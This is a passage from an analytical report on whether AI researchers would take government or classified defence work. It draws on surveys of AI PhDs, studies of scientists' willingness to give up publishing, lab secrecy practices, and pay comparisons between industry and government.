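Students also underestimated how many of their peers shared their objections. While 30 percent reported a concern or strong concern about military use, only 17 percent thought that most job-seeking graduates felt that way. If employees make the same mistake, some may keep quiet because they think they are alone, which makes other objectors feel alone too. Nobody has tested this at Google, but the possibility is another reason not to treat a short list of signatures as evidence that everyone else consents.

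## Would researchers accept government jobs and secrecy?

In CSET's survey of recent AI PhDs, 31 percent were at least somewhat likely to consider a government job, compared with 75 percent for academia, 68 percent for a large company, 44 percent for a small company, and 34 percent for a non-profit. "Government" included civilian agencies, so the share who would consider a job at DOD is presumably lower.

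Respondents tended to favor the sector they already worked in, and the sample had too many academics, so the 75 percent is probably too high. Government gained little from this tendency, since at most 8 percent of respondents worked there.

### Why government jobs rank low

Aiken and colleagues asked the PhDs what makes a job attractive. Four factors stood out, with between 64 and 70 percent calling each extremely important: room for growth, good colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the freedom to pursue their own research interests. Each respondent then rated a typical job in each of two randomly assigned sectors. Government, which 101 people rated, came last on growth, colleagues and research freedom.

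Pay mattered somewhat less. About half called salary extremely important, and respondents found government pay unattractive, though better than pay at non-profits. Government jobs did best on social impact, which they rated somewhat attractive. Most respondents had never worked in government, so their ratings partly reflect its reputation.

Weak recruitment may be part of the problem. Recruiters had contacted most respondents about jobs at companies or universities, but fewer than one in five about a government job. Recruitment may create interest, or agencies may not approach people they expect to say no. Aiken and colleagues couldn't tell whether more recruiting would help. An agency could find out fairly cheaply by contacting a random half of a graduating class.

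### Who could get a clearance

Only US citizens can normally get a security clearance, though agencies can make an exception and give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. Of the 254 PhDs in CSET's survey, 108 (43 percent) were not citizens, so the rule excludes a large part of the pool regardless of whether they would want the work.

It also changes the meaning of the 31 percent figure, which represents about 79 people. Citizens were significantly more likely than non-citizens to consider a government job. If the two groups had been equally interested, about 45 of the 79 would have been citizens, and if no non-citizens had been interested, all 79 would have been. Citizens open to a government job therefore made up between 18 and 31 percent of the whole sample, and between 31 and 54 percent of the citizens in it. A recruiter who approached only citizens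 would find a higher rate of interest than 31 percent, but in a much smaller group.

Some non-citizens will become eligible later. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), which uses the same survey, reports that among non-citizens working in the United States who gave their immigration status, 72 percent were on temporary visas and 28 percent were permanent residents. Most of the non-citizens working there (74 percent) planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. But permanent residents have to wait several years before they can become citizens, which is too long for a project that needs staff now.

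The citizenship rule may exclude fewer people at companies. In CSET's DOD survey, 81 percent of the AI professionals who reported their citizenship were US citizens. But a clearance requirement can still keep citizens from working with some colleagues. One respondent wrote that a downside of DOD work was the trade-off between secrecy and "whom to involve as collaborative partners." Another would have been more willing if international researchers could have access to the projects.

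### What researchers think must be public

Machine-learning researchers feel much more strongly about publishing their methods than about releasing trained models. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84 percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Most respondents would encourage sharing the model, code and training data, but not require it. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

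These answers fit what OpenAI was doing at the time. It released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing fears of misuse. It started with a paper and a smaller version of the model, then released the full model eight months later. A researcher could approve of a staged release and still object to a classified project, which might keep even the high-level description of the research secret.

The same survey found that 59 percent of respondents supported pre-publication review, 20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat. Zhang and colleagues defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication when work might do harm. The discussion includes the lead and senior authors, lasts at least an hour, and can end in a decision not to publish parts of the research.

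Classification is very different from pre-publication review, in which the authors help decide what to withhold and can presumably still publish most of what they wrote. Under classification, officials decide, the restriction can cover the whole project, and anyone who publishes anyway risks prosecution. Review is also meant to prevent harm, while classification is meant to keep information from a country's adversaries. A researcher might support review out of fear that a military would misuse the work, and people who gave AI safety a higher priority were more likely to support it. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 59 percent who supported review as potential recruits for secret projects.

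### Clearances and publishing limits as objections

CSET's DOD survey came closest to asking about secrecy directly. When Aiken and colleagues gave 76 AI professionals a list of possible downsides to DOD work, clearance requirements and publishing restrictions were both common choices. Only 1 of the 17 people who felt negative about DOD work chose clearance requirements, a significantly smaller share than among those who felt positive. The two groups did not differ significantly on publishing restrictions.

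DOD's supporters complained more about clearances, perhaps because they could imagine taking the job and so noticed what would make it unpleasant. People who object to DOD's purpose may never consider the paperwork. Some supporters had also done DOD-funded work before and may have been speaking from experience. Either way, clearances put off the people DOD has the best chance of hiring.

The responses about publishing limits are harder to interpret. The limits were a common complaint, but fewer people said that loosening them would make them more willing to work on a DOD project than said so of a defensive purpose or stronger safety commitments. They may have found the limits annoying but tolerable. Or many of them may have been engineers who didn't publish anyway, in which case we can't infer much about researchers whose careers depend on papers.

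CSET's survey has no similar result for clearances because they weren't among the nine factors it listed. One respondent wrote in "lack of security clearance requirements" as something that would help. Others might have chosen it if CSET had offered it.

### Does a publishing culture rule out secret work?

A common argument is that scientists trained to publish will refuse jobs where they can't. Economists have tested a version of this by asking how much pay scientists give up to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. For the same person, offers from more science-oriented employers came with lower wages, even when Stern looked only at jobs outside academia.

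Stern found the trade-off between pay and publishing only by comparing job offers made to the same person. For example, a firm that allows publishing might offer a strong biologist $100,000 and a weaker one $70,000, while a firm that forbids it offers them $110,000 and $80,000. Either biologist would have to give up $10,000 to publish. But if the strong one takes the publishing job and the weaker one takes the other, the publishing job appears to pay $20,000 more because it went to the stronger biologist.

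Later surveys show wide variation around the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing policies. Some wanted much more money to give up publishing, while others seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, a study of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates, Sauermann and Roach (2014) found that virtually no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so without extra pay.

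A secret project could therefore find willing scientists, but perhaps not the best ones. Candidates from top institutions, and those who thought highly of their own ability, asked for more money to stop publishing. Sauermann and Roach conclude in *The Price of Silence* that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. These studies covered biologists and scientists in general, well before the current market for AI researchers. The two surveys also measured what people said they would accept, rather than what they actually accepted.

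AI companies have since tested that conclusion on a large scale. Google DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026). Former staff said it also held back research that made Google's models look bad (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators publish about their models, citing trade secrets, according to Stan (2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

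Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees have published five or more papers as first or corresponding author on the company's behalf, according to a study led by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis, which the journalist 许 (2026) describes in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. More than half of the 317 AI start-ups in the study, all valued at over $1 billion, had no such paper. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals, so its figures overstate the companies' secrecy.

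AI researchers keep joining companies. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working outside universities rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Those who left academia for good then published 65 percent fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

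Not all of that decline in papers is due to secrecy. The same researchers obtained far more patents, which are public, after they moved. Some probably stopped writing papers because their new job was to build products. Those who moved may also have cared least about publishing, in which case their choices don't show what the remaining academics would do.

Recent departures from DeepMind are a better test, because they involve people who had chosen a lab known for its research. Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, told Fortune that DeepMind did worse in competing for staff as it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. But of those who left in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If they had left mainly to publish freely, more would probably have gone to universities.

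Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists what top researchers weigh when choosing an employer: money, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. The list doesn't include publishing, so the strong claim that people from a publishing culture won't do secret work is wrong for commercial secrecy.

### Company secrets and classified information

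Company secrecy is still much easier to accept than classification. An AI researcher at a company can usually discuss unpublished work with colleagues, often including foreign ones. On a classified project, researchers can discuss the work only with cleared colleagues who need to know, and often only inside a secure building where phones are banned. Company secrets also tend to lose their value quickly. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months, while information can stay classified for decades.

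Classification also makes it harder to change jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia, so papers are useful even to people who don't want to become professors. A researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing can still point to a famous model and say in general terms which part they worked on. After five years on a classified project, the same person might have little to show an employer whose staff lack clearances. This would matter most to people early in their careers, since established researchers already have a reputation.

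Secrecy would also limit researchers' freedom to object. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that top AI researchers are outspoken online and have repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. Google's staff could campaign against the company's classified agreement because they knew it existed. Someone inside a classified project who disliked how DOD used a model could complain to superiors or an inspector general, but describing the problem to a journalist could be a crime. For researchers who already distrust the military, that may be a stronger reason to refuse than the loss of publications, but this is a guess because none of the four surveys asked about it.

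### What secrecy would cost

AI companies pay enough to make up for a good deal of secrecy. A research scientist in generative AI with two years' experience can earn a base salary of up to $260,000, and some total packages reach $1 million, according to Allwork.Space's *Fresh AI Talent In Their 20s Pull In Six-Figure Salaries* (2025). Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 in academia. More recently, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years.

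The main US civil service pay scale stops at a little under $200,000, although some agencies can pay more. Many AI researchers accept a modest salary, but most of them work at universities, where they can publish and choose their own topics. Others give up some of that freedom for the higher pay and computing power at companies. Researchers who took a classified government job would have to accept both lower pay and secrecy.

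The government can avoid part of this problem by leaving the work to contractors, whose cleared staff earn company salaries. It can also appeal to motives other than money. In a 2025 survey by G42, an AI company, people working with AI said that pay mattered less to them than cutting-edge projects and the freedom to experiment. G42 recruits such people itself, so its survey deserves some caution, but the PhDs in CSET's survey had similar priorities. A classified project might well offer fascinating problems and data unavailable elsewhere, but recruiters can't describe the most interesting parts to candidates who don't yet have a clearance.
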